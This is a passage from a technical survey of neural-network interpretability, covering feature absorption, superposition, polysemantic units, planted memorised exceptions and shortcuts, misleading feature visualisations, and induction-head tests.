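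Chanin and colleagues then trained small autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoder recovered each feature perfectly when the features occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

Absorption can also be partial. In one variant, the general property varied in strength. Its feature fired weakly, at 0.22, when both properties were at full strength, and did not fire when the general property dropped to 0.75. In another variant, the specific property occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature fired at 0.67 when both properties were present, compared with 1.00 when the general property was present alone. A test that counts any non-zero activation as firing would miss the partial absorption in this second variant.

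### Measuring absorption

To detect absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed to know when the model's activations contained the first-letter information. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, to identify each letter. They then looked for the autoencoder features that detect the same letter. There may be several, because an autoencoder can harmlessly split a property in two, with one feature for a capital L and another for a small l. They counted an additional feature as part of such a split if including it raised F1 by more than 0.03.

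Next, they collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these features. For each token, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero, called *ablation*, would change the model's preference for the correct letter over the others. A token counted as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeded the second-largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

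Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma. It was more common in autoencoders with more features and in those that allowed fewer features to be active at once. Autoencoders for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B also had it.

The rates depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by inspecting examples. They are probably underestimates, because the method misses cases where several features together absorb the general feature's role and cases where the general feature still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token, so ablating features on the original token has little effect.

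Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting an autoencoder's size or sparsity won't solve absorption. They suggest training a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions, which had already helped other researchers split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "physicist" and "starts with E". They also suggest penalties designed for properties that form hierarchies. They didn't test whether either approach solves absorption.

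### The model's exception or the autoencoder's

The feature is silent on "short", but Chanin and colleagues found that a probe can still detect the S in the model's activations on that word, and that the model can name the letter. This is evidence against the explanation that the model itself treats "short" as an exception. If it did, we would expect the S information to be missing from those activations, and the model would have to spell the word some other way or get it wrong.

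A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so ablation experiments tested whether the model used this information. The "short" feature points in the probe's direction only about a fifth as much as the general feature does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's answer. Once the probe's direction was removed from the feature, ablating the rest of it no longer had a significant effect. For this word, then, the gap comes from the autoencoder. The artificial data supports this, since it contained no exceptions and the autoencoder introduced them anyway.

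Features may be silent for different reasons. The absorption rate leaves out any word that the probe gets wrong, which is where a real exception in the model would be most likely to appear. Some words that the probe gets right also fail the thresholds, and the cause of those gaps is still unknown. A gap in a neuron's firing is not ambiguous in this way, because the neuron is part of the model. If it fires on 1959 and not on 2003, the gap is in the model, although other neurons may make up for it.

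A description of the feature itself still has to include the exception, because its encoder has in effect learned "starts with S, but not *short*", whatever the model does. "Starts with S" may describe a direction in the model well and still be wrong for the unit. A researcher who relied on this feature to detect S-words would miss *short* every time.

### Properties that never come apart

"Short" is a common word, so ordinary text contains plenty of evidence against the simple description of the S feature. Reading the feature's top activations won't reveal this evidence, because "short" never appears among them, but listing common S-words that don't activate the feature will. The same approach finds false positives like those in the retest of GPT-2's neurons, as long as someone searches for words that fit the description instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample.

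Natural data is much less useful when two possible causes always occur together, like the lung opacity and hospital markings in the X-ray example. The Quora questions that activated BERT's neuron 221 were all about songs, but they also had similar wording and put the song's title in quotation marks. A different collection can separate these properties only if it contains sentences with some of them but not others.

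*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in image networks. A network can recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of other breeds' features, such as a Sussex spaniel's snout. Formulas like those of La Rosa and Gilpin can include "not", so a search might return "setter and not spaniel". But Hesse and colleagues point out that such a formula can fit just because the neuron's activity never overlaps with spaniels in the test images. The fit doesn't show that a spaniel's snout would lower the activation. Ordinary photographs of a setter contain no spaniel features, so a neuron that responds only to setter features and one that is also suppressed by spaniel features can respond to these photographs in the same way. An experimenter could distinguish the two neurons by adding a spaniel's snout to a picture of a setter and seeing whether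 the activation falls.

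## Units with a second function on rare inputs

A unit can follow a simple rule on nearly all the inputs that activate it and also respond to something rare and unrelated. For example, a neuron might fire on French text and on the name of one obscure chemical. Such a unit is polysemantic. A rule that covers only French describes most of the neuron's behaviour but leaves out part of what it computes. The neuron would also fire on the chemical's name in new sentences, so this response is not a memorised exception.

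The main explanation for units like this is *superposition*, where a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share them.

### Why rare features share units

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in very small networks. Their artificial inputs are lists of features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers and rebuilds it. Training penalises errors more heavily on more important features.

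The smallest case has two features, x and y, and one hidden number h. The network can use h for x alone and output a constant guess for y, or it can store both by setting h = x − y and reading x as max(0, h) and y as max(0, −h). If only one feature is present, the second method recovers it exactly. If x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, then h = 0.3, and the network wrongly outputs 0.3 for x and 0 for y.

Suppose the two features are equally important and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. Storing both gives an average squared error of p²/3, because errors happen only when both are present. Storing x alone gives p/3 − p²/4, which is the variance of y. Storing both is better whenever p is below 4/7. If each feature appears in 1% of inputs, storing both reduces the error about a hundredfold.

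In this example h can be negative, but many neurons replace negative totals with zero. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with five such neurons and ten features of decreasing importance. For each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

| Share of inputs that contain a given feature | Neurons devoted to one feature | Features represented |
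|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 5 |
| 20% to 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10 |

When the features are rarest, each one activates a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so each of the ten features can have its own pair, and each neuron then responds to four features.

Larger networks, with 100 features and 40 neurons, had to compute the absolute value of each feature. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. The primary feature causes almost all of such a neuron's strongest activations, and the secondary features appear only among its weaker ones. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had already described similar neurons in language models.

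Which features share a unit depends partly on how often they occur together. The small networks tended to represent two features that never occurred together in the same dimension with opposite signs, and to keep features that always occurred together in separate dimensions if there was room. We should therefore expect a unit's rare function to appear on inputs where its main function is absent, so a researcher who tests a French neuron mostly on French text could miss it.

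Rarity also makes a feature less worth representing. In one experiment with five features in two dimensions, the best solution dropped a feature once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Representing a rare feature has to reduce the training error enough to outweigh the interference it causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. That may be true of what users need, but training responds only to a feature's effect on the training error, so it does not favor giving a separate unit to a safety-critical feature that hardly affects that error.

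### Polysemantic units without superposition

Polysemantic neurons can also appear when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by whether the features' directions overlap, because orthogonal features can still be rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose feature A adds its value to both of two neurons, while feature B adds its value to the first and subtracts it from the second. The first neuron responds to both features, but they don't interfere, because half the sum of the two neurons recovers A exactly and half the difference recovers B.

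Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. Lecomte et al. show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and that training can then strengthen the overlap. If 1,000 features are each assigned at random to one of 10,000 neurons, each of the 499,500 pairs of features has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about 50 pairs will start on the same one. Training may separate some of them.

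Training choices also affect whether neurons respond to one feature or to several (polysemantic neurons). *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features. Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached the same error with very different numbers of single-feature neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one dedicated neuron each and another five had two. Starting the neurons with negative constants, so that weak inputs don't activate them, produced mostly single-feature neurons at every learning rate tested. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't prove that the network needed to use it for several features.

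In other cases the neuron has one function, but the observer is looking for the wrong concept. A post titled *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a network that multiplies x by y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Its neurons respond to sums and differences, so someone who varies x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both variables. A commenter on the post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a unit that tracks entropy. The unit responds when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes it is polysemantic.

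### Shared neurons in trained language models

These explanations don't account very well for a neuron that responds to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven". Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found this neuron in the smallest of the seven Pythia language models they studied, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). They had searched for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "social security", but not to the same words in other combinations. Many neurons did this almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

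Phrases are well suited to superposition because two different phrases of the same length can't end at the same position in a text. Gurnee and colleagues show how a model could tell phrases apart even when they share neurons. Three neurons in one layer all fire on "social security", and each also fires on many other things, which differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations is higher for "social security" than for nearly anything else. A rule for any one of these neurons would have to list many phrases, but a simple rule describes the sum quite well.

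Gurnee and colleagues found less sign that properties of a whole passage, such as being in French or in a particular programming language, share neurons. Several neurons in the middle layers appear to respond to one such property each. The researchers stress that they can't prove these neurons respond to nothing else, because a very rare additional trigger would probably not appear in random samples or change any summary statistic.

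### Ten firings in a million positions

Suppose a researcher records a unit's activity at a million positions of text. The unit fires 10,000 times for its main function and 10 times, at half its maximum strength, for a rare one. A perfect rule for the main function covers 99.9% of the firings and correctly predicts whether the unit fires at 999,990 of the million positions.

Suppose 10 of a unit's 10,010 firings come from its rare function, and none of those 10 exceeds half the unit's maximum activation. If at least 20 of the main function's firings are stronger than that, a list of the 20 strongest activations shows only the main function. A random sample of 100 firings has about a 9.5% chance of including a rare one (1 − (1 − 10/10,010)^100). For a 95% chance, a researcher has to read about 2,600 firings, more than a quarter of the total, and could still easily dismiss a single odd sentence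 as noise.

A unit can score well on a test set for a rule and still activate often on inputs that don't fit the rule. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings. The test set drew its negative examples from all tokens outside titles, and hardly any of those are in headings.

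One remedy is to divide the range of activation strengths into bands and read some examples from each. This works well if the rare function activates the unit at about half strength and the main function seldom does. If the middle band contains the ten rare firings and 90 main ones, 20 examples from that band will include a rare firing about 90% of the time. But if the main firings are spread evenly over ten bands, each band contains about 1,000 and the chance falls to 18%. Reading 20 examples from each band is then no better than reading 200 random firings.

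**Using a second corpus.** A second corpus helps if the rare trigger is more common in it. If the trigger is 100 times as common and the main function still causes 10,000 firings, the rare function causes 1,000, and a sample of 100 firings will contain about nine from the rare function. Choosing the text is difficult. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at a neuron's strongest activations in text where its main function should be absent. For a neuron that responds to French, that means text with little French.

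A unit's strongest examples can also change when more text of the same kind is searched. Gurnee and colleagues saw a mixture of phrases when they looked at the "prime factors" neuron on 300 million tokens. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A rare function can therefore produce stronger activations than the common ones, and the top examples may show only the rare one. This is a variant of the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

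*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) groups a neuron's inputs by what made it fire. The method compares the products of inputs and weights before the neuron adds them up, and puts firings with similar patterns of products in the same cluster. For example, if both weights are 1, the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 3) each give a total of 3, but from different products.

Foote applied this to GPT-2 small, using 10,000 pieces of web text and up to 100 strong activations per neuron. One neuron had six distinct clusters. In another, a common behaviour outnumbered a rare one by almost 50 to 1, so the rare cluster can have contained only about two examples, which is enough to suggest a second function but not to establish one. Foote also used only activations of at least 75% of a neuron's maximum, so his analysis would have missed the half-strength function in the example above.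 A lower threshold and a larger sample would fix these problems but produce many more firings to process. Clustering keeps the reading manageable because a researcher can look at a few examples from each cluster instead of thousands of sentences.

**Decomposition into sparse features.** A sparse autoencoder could in principle give each function its own feature. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that autoencoder features become polysemantic when the underlying features often occur together. A unit's common and rare functions hardly ever occur together, so this should seldom merge them. The autoencoder is more likely to learn no feature for the rare function, because ten positions in a million contribute very little to its training error. Absorption can also leave gaps in the features it does learn. Good scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found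 the right features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

Clustering a large sample seems the best first step when studying a single neuron, because it doesn't require a guess about the rare trigger. A second corpus is better when there is a guess to test.

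### How common these units are

Estimates depend heavily on what counts as a separate function. The post on polysemanticity reports that Geva and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. It also notes that GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons captured more than half the variation in activity for only 1.7% of them. The other neurons could be polysemantic, or each could have a single function that is hard to put into words.

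*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a GPT-2 neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. The two classes in a collection of film reviews shared over 60% of their most active neurons, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But a neuron that responds to film vocabulary would be active for both classes without having two functions.

Words with several meanings can also inflate the count. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier work didn't check whether the inputs for a neuron's supposedly separate concepts contained the same word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in articles about rivers and in articles about money may simply detect the word. None of these measurements isolates functions as rare as ten firings in a million, so a neuron that appears to have one function on a few thousand examples could have several others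 that rare.

The same concern applies to attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. According to the post, many heads also seem to correspond to several unrelated concepts, and most of its claims about neurons apply to heads too. A researcher who has studied a head only on prompts for one task has little evidence about what it does on other prompts.

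### Telling a second function from noise

Some rare firings have no function. Superposition produces them because a feature slightly activates units that mainly represent other features. In the toy networks, negative constants at the output remove much of this interference. If the rest of the network removes a firing's effect in this way, the unit doesn't have a second function in any useful sense, even if the same phrase triggers the firing every time.

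How strongly a unit fires is a poor guide to whether the network uses that firing. Elhage and colleagues found neurons that store one feature with an input weight of about 2 and a second with an input weight of about ½ and the opposite sign. At full strength, the second feature activates the neuron only a quarter as much as the first. But the output weights are ½ for the first feature and 2 for the second, so both produce an output of 1. When the first feature is present, the neuron would also send 2 × 2 = 4 to the second feature's output, but a separate neuron suppresses this false signal.

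A better test is whether later parts of the model use the firing. The researcher can write new sentences that contain the suspected trigger and check that the unit still fires. Setting the unit to zero at just those positions should then change the model's predictions consistently, and by more than it does at other positions where the unit fires equally weakly. Shi and colleagues likewise hold that a strong claim about a feature requires intervening on it and measuring what the model does differently.

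An average over ordinary text would hide the effect. If zeroing the unit raises the prediction error by 1 at each of the ten positions, the average over a million positions rises by only 0.00001. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model, the error on French text rose by 8%, while other text was nearly unaffected. This is evidence that the neuron mainly serves French text, but it doesn't rule out a second function on rare inputs in the other text.

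The second function may be real even if zeroing the unit changes nothing, because several neurons can contribute to the same function. For example, three neurons together signal "social security", and if one is zeroed, the other two might be enough. The researcher would have to zero all three at once to find out whether the model relies on them.

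## Networks trained so that the right answer is known

Nobody knows for certain whether a unit in an ordinary network has memorised exceptions or follows a correlated feature, so researchers can't check whether a test gives the right answer. They can check this if they put the exceptions or the correlated feature into the training data themselves, or build a misleading unit by hand.

### Wrong sums in the training data

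Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 97. They used half of the 9,409 possible pairs for training and gave 35% of the training pairs, about 1,650, a random answer. The other half kept their correct answers and served as a test set.

No rule connects the random answers, so a network can only reproduce them by memorising them. A network with 500 hidden neurons did this and also learned to add. It reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, so it departs from addition on about a third of the pairs it trained on. Its behavioural agreement with addition is still close to 100% on the test set. Testing on held-out pairs can't reveal the exceptions, just as new windows couldn't reveal *gag* and *bed* in the toy example.

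To find out which neurons did what, Doshi and colleagues relied on knowing what a correct solution looks like. One of the team, Andrey Gromov, had already worked out a set of weights that solves the task. Each hidden neuron has a frequency f and two offsets, a and b. For inputs m and n it computes

(cos(2πfm/97 + a) + cos(2πfn/97 + b))²,

and its weight to the output for answer q is proportional to cos(2πfq/97 + a + b). Multiplying these together gives several cosine terms, only one of which contains neither a nor b:

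½ cos(2πf(m + n − q)/97).

The offsets vary at random between neurons, so the terms that contain them tend to cancel when the network sums over its neurons. The remaining term is at its maximum in every neuron when q is the right answer. For any other q, it cancels across frequencies. Each neuron that contributes to the sum has weights that rise and fall at one frequency, but no single neuron computes the sum.

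There is no reason to expect memorising neurons to look like this, so Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron with the *inverse participation ratio*. To calculate it, they split the neuron's weights into frequency components, square each component's share of the total power, and add up the results. The score is 1 if one component has all the power, 0.25 if four share it equally, and about 0.01 if it is spread evenly over all 97.

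In the network that had learned both the rule and the wrong answers, the scores fell into a high group and a low group. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, starting with those that had the lowest scores. Accuracy on the corrupted training pairs fell steadily, while accuracy on the clean training pairs and the test pairs stayed high. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons instead, test accuracy fell and the network kept reproducing the wrong answers. This second run shows that memorised answers don't disappear first regardless of which neurons are removed.

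A network doesn't always memorise the wrong answers in its training data as exceptions. Under strong weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, the network gave the true sum even for the corrupted pairs. It scored about 65% against the partly corrupted training labels and 100% on the test set.

The clean division into two groups of neurons also depends on the network. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, ran a similar experiment modulo 113 with neurons that replace negative totals with zero instead of squaring all totals. Removing low-scoring neurons improved test accuracy only to a limited extent. Keeping every neuron but only the strongest frequency in its weights worked much better, giving nearly perfect test accuracy even for networks trained with 80% wrong answers. The removed part of the weights, run as a separate network,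 could still reproduce many of the wrong answers but did poorly on new sums.

Many of these neurons therefore seem to carry part of the rule and part of the exceptions. In a wide enough network, Liu and Lu could still select two separate sets of neurons, one that did best on new sums and one that reproduced the wrong answers. The neurons outside the first set must also have held some of the rule, because filtering the first set by frequency worked less well than filtering the whole network.

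Filtering by frequency works only because the researchers know that the solution is periodic. We rarely know this much about a unit in a language model, so we may not be able to use the same method there.

### One neuron before and after memorisation

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found planted exceptions inside individual neurons that otherwise followed a simple rule. They trained small language models on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had an answer that was wrong in every digit. The model first learned to add. At step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit on nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

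Du and colleagues could therefore compare the same neuron on the same input before and after memorisation. One neuron fires strongly when the sum is between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data contained the false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true sum is 7564). The neuron's activation on this input was 2.07 before memorisation and 0.18 afterwards, while its response to other sums kept the same general shape. This is much like the comparator with two exceptions in the toy example.

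They then ran the finished model with a whole layer's activations replaced by those from the earlier version. Doing this in the higher layers removed much of the memorised behaviour but hardly affected answers to new sums. This is good evidence that small changes to rule-following neurons store the exceptions, at least in this model.

Whether a test finds such exceptions depends heavily on where its inputs come from. This task has 16 million possible sums, of which 2,000 are corrupted. A random sample of 3,000 from all possible sums has about a 69% chance of containing no corrupted ones, whereas 60 sums from the training data have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. A researcher looking for memorised exceptions should therefore sample from the training data if it is available. Memorisation may also affect the neuron's response to other sums. Du and colleagues mapped that response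 on 200,000 sums from outside the training set and found that the map was noisier after memorisation.

Du and colleagues also argue that the model doesn't store the wrong answers in a simple lookup table. In the third of the model's four layers, they could still read off the correct first digit for about half of the corrupted sums. In another task, a model trained with some wrong answers had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A table indexed by the question wouldn't need the mentor's identity. But when they removed that identity from the model's activations, the model also got worse at reproducing the memorised wrong answers.

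Another of their arguments is weaker. They disabled the attention heads that carry particular parts of the input and found that memorised answers often became only moderately less likely. They would expect a lookup table to fail under this test, but a table that accepts approximate matches would also degrade gradually.

### A letter that appears once

A wrong answer conflicts with the rule, so a network has to memorise it to fit the training data. A network may not need to memorise a detail that appears in only one image, since the rest of the image is enough to classify it. To test whether networks memorise such details anyway, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, added a small letter A to the corner of a single correctly labelled training image, which they call a canary. They chose 100 canaries at random from each of two datasets,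 one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and trained a separate network for each canary.

To see whether a network had memorised the letter, they added it to other images from the canary's class and measured the network's confidence in that class. They compared the letter's effect with that of a random patch in the same place. For one of the digit canaries with the largest effects, average confidence was 0.50 with the letter and 0.44 with random patches. For some canaries the letter had less effect than a random patch, so the networks did not always memorise it.

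Chance in training can affect whether a network learns a planted exception. When Hartley and Tsaftaris trained on the same canary five times with different random seeds, some canaries had a positive score in one run and a negative score in another. This makes it harder to judge a method that finds no exception, because the method may be right if the network never learned the planted one. Doshi and colleagues could check directly whether a network had learned its exceptions by looking at its accuracy on the corrupted pairs.

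Hartley and Tsaftaris also found a hidden unit that fired when the letter was present but not for random patches. Another unit fired for both, so it seems to detect that something is in the corner. Without the random patches, a researcher could easily have labelled both units as letter detectors. The networks in this analysis all used the same seed, so the first unit's starting weights may already have suited the letter. Training a network on the same images without the letter would help show whether they did.

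Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not stop networks from memorising the letter, although it did stop networks from memorising wrong sums in the experiments by Doshi and colleagues. A likely reason is that the letter appears on a correctly labelled image, so relying on it doesn't conflict with anything else the network learns. A later paper, *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample* (Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023), reports that memorisation is more likely when the unique feature is an instance of a rare concept.

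### Location instead of shape

Researchers can plant a correlated feature by making two properties coincide in every training example. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data:

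- Shape: stars and moons have different outlines.
- Pixel count: moons are smaller, so they contain fewer white pixels.
- Location: each object appears only in its own two corners.

New pictures with the same arrangement can't show whether the network uses location, shape or pixel count, because all three give the right answer. When the objects appeared in other positions, the network did no better than guessing. Moving the objects changes neither their shape nor their pixel count, so the network must have relied on location.

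A network does not necessarily learn the rule that is simplest to write down. This one learned the location rule, even though pixel count is a plain sum over the image. The location rule has the form of XOR, since an object is a star when exactly one of "top" and "left" is true. The network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

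### A unit built to mislead

Researchers can also design a network so that a method for interpreting it gives misleading results. *Feature visualisation* is a common way to find out what a unit in an image network detects. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation, until a recognisable pattern appears. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built units whose visualisations show something unrelated to what the units detect in photographs.

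Their circuit starts with two existing units in InceptionV1, one for feathers (F) and one for donuts (D). They added a classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a feature visualisation. Two intermediate units then compute, in effect,

B = max(0, D − kE) and C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. The final unit, A, is the sum of B and C. On a photograph E is 1, so B is zero and A responds to feathers. During visualisation E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The method therefore produces a picture of a donut for a unit that detects feathers.

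Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

A second design, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that visualisations usually drive a unit to much higher activations than photographs do. The researchers added units that stay inactive below those higher levels. In a layer of ResNet-50, another image network, this made the 512 visualisations nearly identical without changing accuracy on photographs.

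These altered units behave almost exactly as before on ordinary photographs, so testing them on such photographs can't reveal the planted part. The visualisation shows only that part, and running real photographs through the unit would expose the mismatch between the visualisation and the unit's ordinary behaviour.

### What the extremes of a function leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies even if no one has tampered with the network. They assume a perfect visualisation method, which finds a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. They then ask how well someone could predict the unit's activation on any other input using only these.

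Guessing the midpoint between a unit's highest and lowest activations doesn't require looking at the visualisation, and the guess is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no method of using the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same extremes whose behaviour in between is different enough that the prediction fails on at least one of them.

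Suppose a function of one number between 0 and 1 has its lowest value, 0, at 0 and its highest value, 1, at 1. It might stay close to 0 until just before the end, or it might jump almost to 1 straight away, so its value at 0.5 could be close to either 0 or 1. Knowing that the function only ever increases doesn't settle which, because that is true in both cases. Knowing the extremes guarantees accurate prediction only for very restricted functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

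The theorem rules out inferring a unit's general behaviour from its extremes alone. It is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the functions that make visualisations fail. Researchers can also record a unit's activations on real images.

### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

An ordinary network is unlikely to contain the donut circuit. To look for a similar effect, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether a visualisation of, for example, the cat unit in an unaltered InceptionV1 activates the same earlier units as photographs of cats. They used a scale on which photographs of the same class have a similarity of 1 and photographs of different classes have a similarity of 0. Visualisations scored close to 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and became more similar to photographs of their class only in the last third.

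So the separate routes in the planted circuit have some counterpart in a normal network. But this is weaker evidence that the descriptions are wrong, because a visualisation can activate unusual units in early layers and still show something that the final unit detects in photographs.

Planted errors in training data may also differ from natural ones. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong, so the amount of corruption in these experiments isn't always extreme. But planted errors are usually random, while people tend to confuse particular things, such as wolves and huskies. A network could learn a consistent confusion as a rule instead of memorising each case. Planted errors may also be repeated more often. Doshi and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps on the full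 dataset, so their network was trained on every wrong sum 2,000 times, whereas a language model may be trained on a rare phrase only a handful of times.

A method that works on planted cases can do much worse on natural ones. In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) tested whether neuron activity can reveal memorisation without specially designed test inputs. They measured how varied each neuron's activations are across inputs and how much one neuron's activation reveals about another's. They expected a network that relies on a shortcut to have uniform, redundant neurons, and one that memorises individual examples to have varied, dissimilar ones.

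The researchers introduced shortcuts by linking digits to colours or film reviews to particular adjectives, and induced memorisation by shuffling labels. They then ranked the networks by each measure and compared each ranking with one based on accuracy on suitable test data. The rank correlations were between 0.60 and 1.00, so at least 80% of pairs of networks were in the same order in both rankings.

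The correlations were between 0.07 and 0.60 for a natural shortcut, gender bias in models that predict occupations from biographies. At the lower end, this is barely better than guessing which of two networks is more biased. Part of the problem may be that the standard measures of bias in this task also agree poorly with one another. Even on planted cases, the method's two measures only compare whole networks and can't identify which unit has memorised something. Bansal and colleagues note that a user needs either a network known to generalise well or some idea of what kind of memorisation to expect.

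Researchers can also use known mechanisms to test the scores they rely on to choose between explanations. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made controlled edits to circuits to create rival candidates of equal size. They started with benchmark circuits whose mechanisms were known and circuits that people had identified in pretrained language models. A standard way to score a circuit is to replace the signals from outside it and measure how closely its output still matches the full model's. They point out that replacing these signals also changes the conditions in which the circuit operates.

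They then applied such a score to circuits found by four automatic methods on four language-model tasks. Depending on the method, the score ranked the worse-behaving circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. A better search won't fix this, because the score can rank the better circuit lower even after the search has found it. The reference circuits for the pretrained models, though, come from earlier interpretability research, so the right answer is certain only for the benchmark circuits.

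## Tests on inputs outside the training distribution

Geirhos and colleagues showed that their network relied on location by moving the stars and moons to new corners, without needing to know the network's weights. The same method works on networks without a planted shortcut, as long as someone can build windows on which the rule and the alternatives to it give different outputs.

### Building windows that separate a rule from its rivals

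Suppose a rule and a correlated feature are either both true or both false on every training window. The training data then lacks windows where only the rule is true, like *did* in the toy example, and windows where only the feature is true, like *bad*. Both kinds are worth testing, because a unit might require both properties and fire on neither window, or accept either property and fire on both.

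To build these windows, a researcher changes the rule's variable while holding the correlated feature fixed, then does the reverse. This is fairly easy with images, where one can draw synthetic curves that differ in a single property. It is harder with text, because replacing a word tends to change the meaning, frequency and number of tokens at once.

If the rival explanation is a lookup table, the researcher has no correlated feature to hold fixed and instead needs windows that the table is unlikely to contain. These should preferably be made of familiar parts, so that the unit can't fail just because a part is new. Nested brackets are convenient because a string of 32 brackets can nest in about 35 million ways. Most of these arrangements will be missing from any training set of ordinary size, even though each uses only familiar symbols.

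Random sequences remove nearly all correlations at once, including those the researcher hasn't thought of. But they also make almost everything else about the input unusual.

### Induction heads on repeated random tokens

The best-known test with random sequences is for *induction heads*, a type of attention head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by two behaviours on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. If token B followed token A the first time, then at the second A the head attends to B (prefix matching) and raises the model's score for B as the next token (copying). The attention a head gives to one earlier token is a single number, so it counts as a unit in the sense used here.

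An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On ordinary text, a head could appear to do this without detecting repeats. At the word "peanut", it might attend to an earlier "butter" because "butter" often follows "peanut". Olsson and colleagues used random sequences to exclude heads that attend to plausible next tokens in this way. The test also makes it very unlikely that the head uses a stored table of token pairs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and an induction head works on pairs that training text hardly ever contains.

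However, the definition doesn't specify a mechanism, and Olsson and colleagues describe two. In their small models, an earlier head copies the identity of each token to the next position, so B's position contains the information that A came before it. The induction head at the second A then attends to positions with that information. In GPT-2 they saw evidence of another method, in which an earlier head copies the position number of the first A to the second A, and the induction head adds one to that number and attends to the token there. Heads of both kinds pass the test.

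The test doesn't fully determine which rule the head follows either. When a sequence repeats exactly, the tokens before both occurrences of A also match, so a head that compares one token and a head that compares two will attend to the same place. A random sequence that contains X A B and Y A C, and later Y A, would distinguish them. The head that compares one token should attend to both B and C, while the head that compares two should attend only to C.

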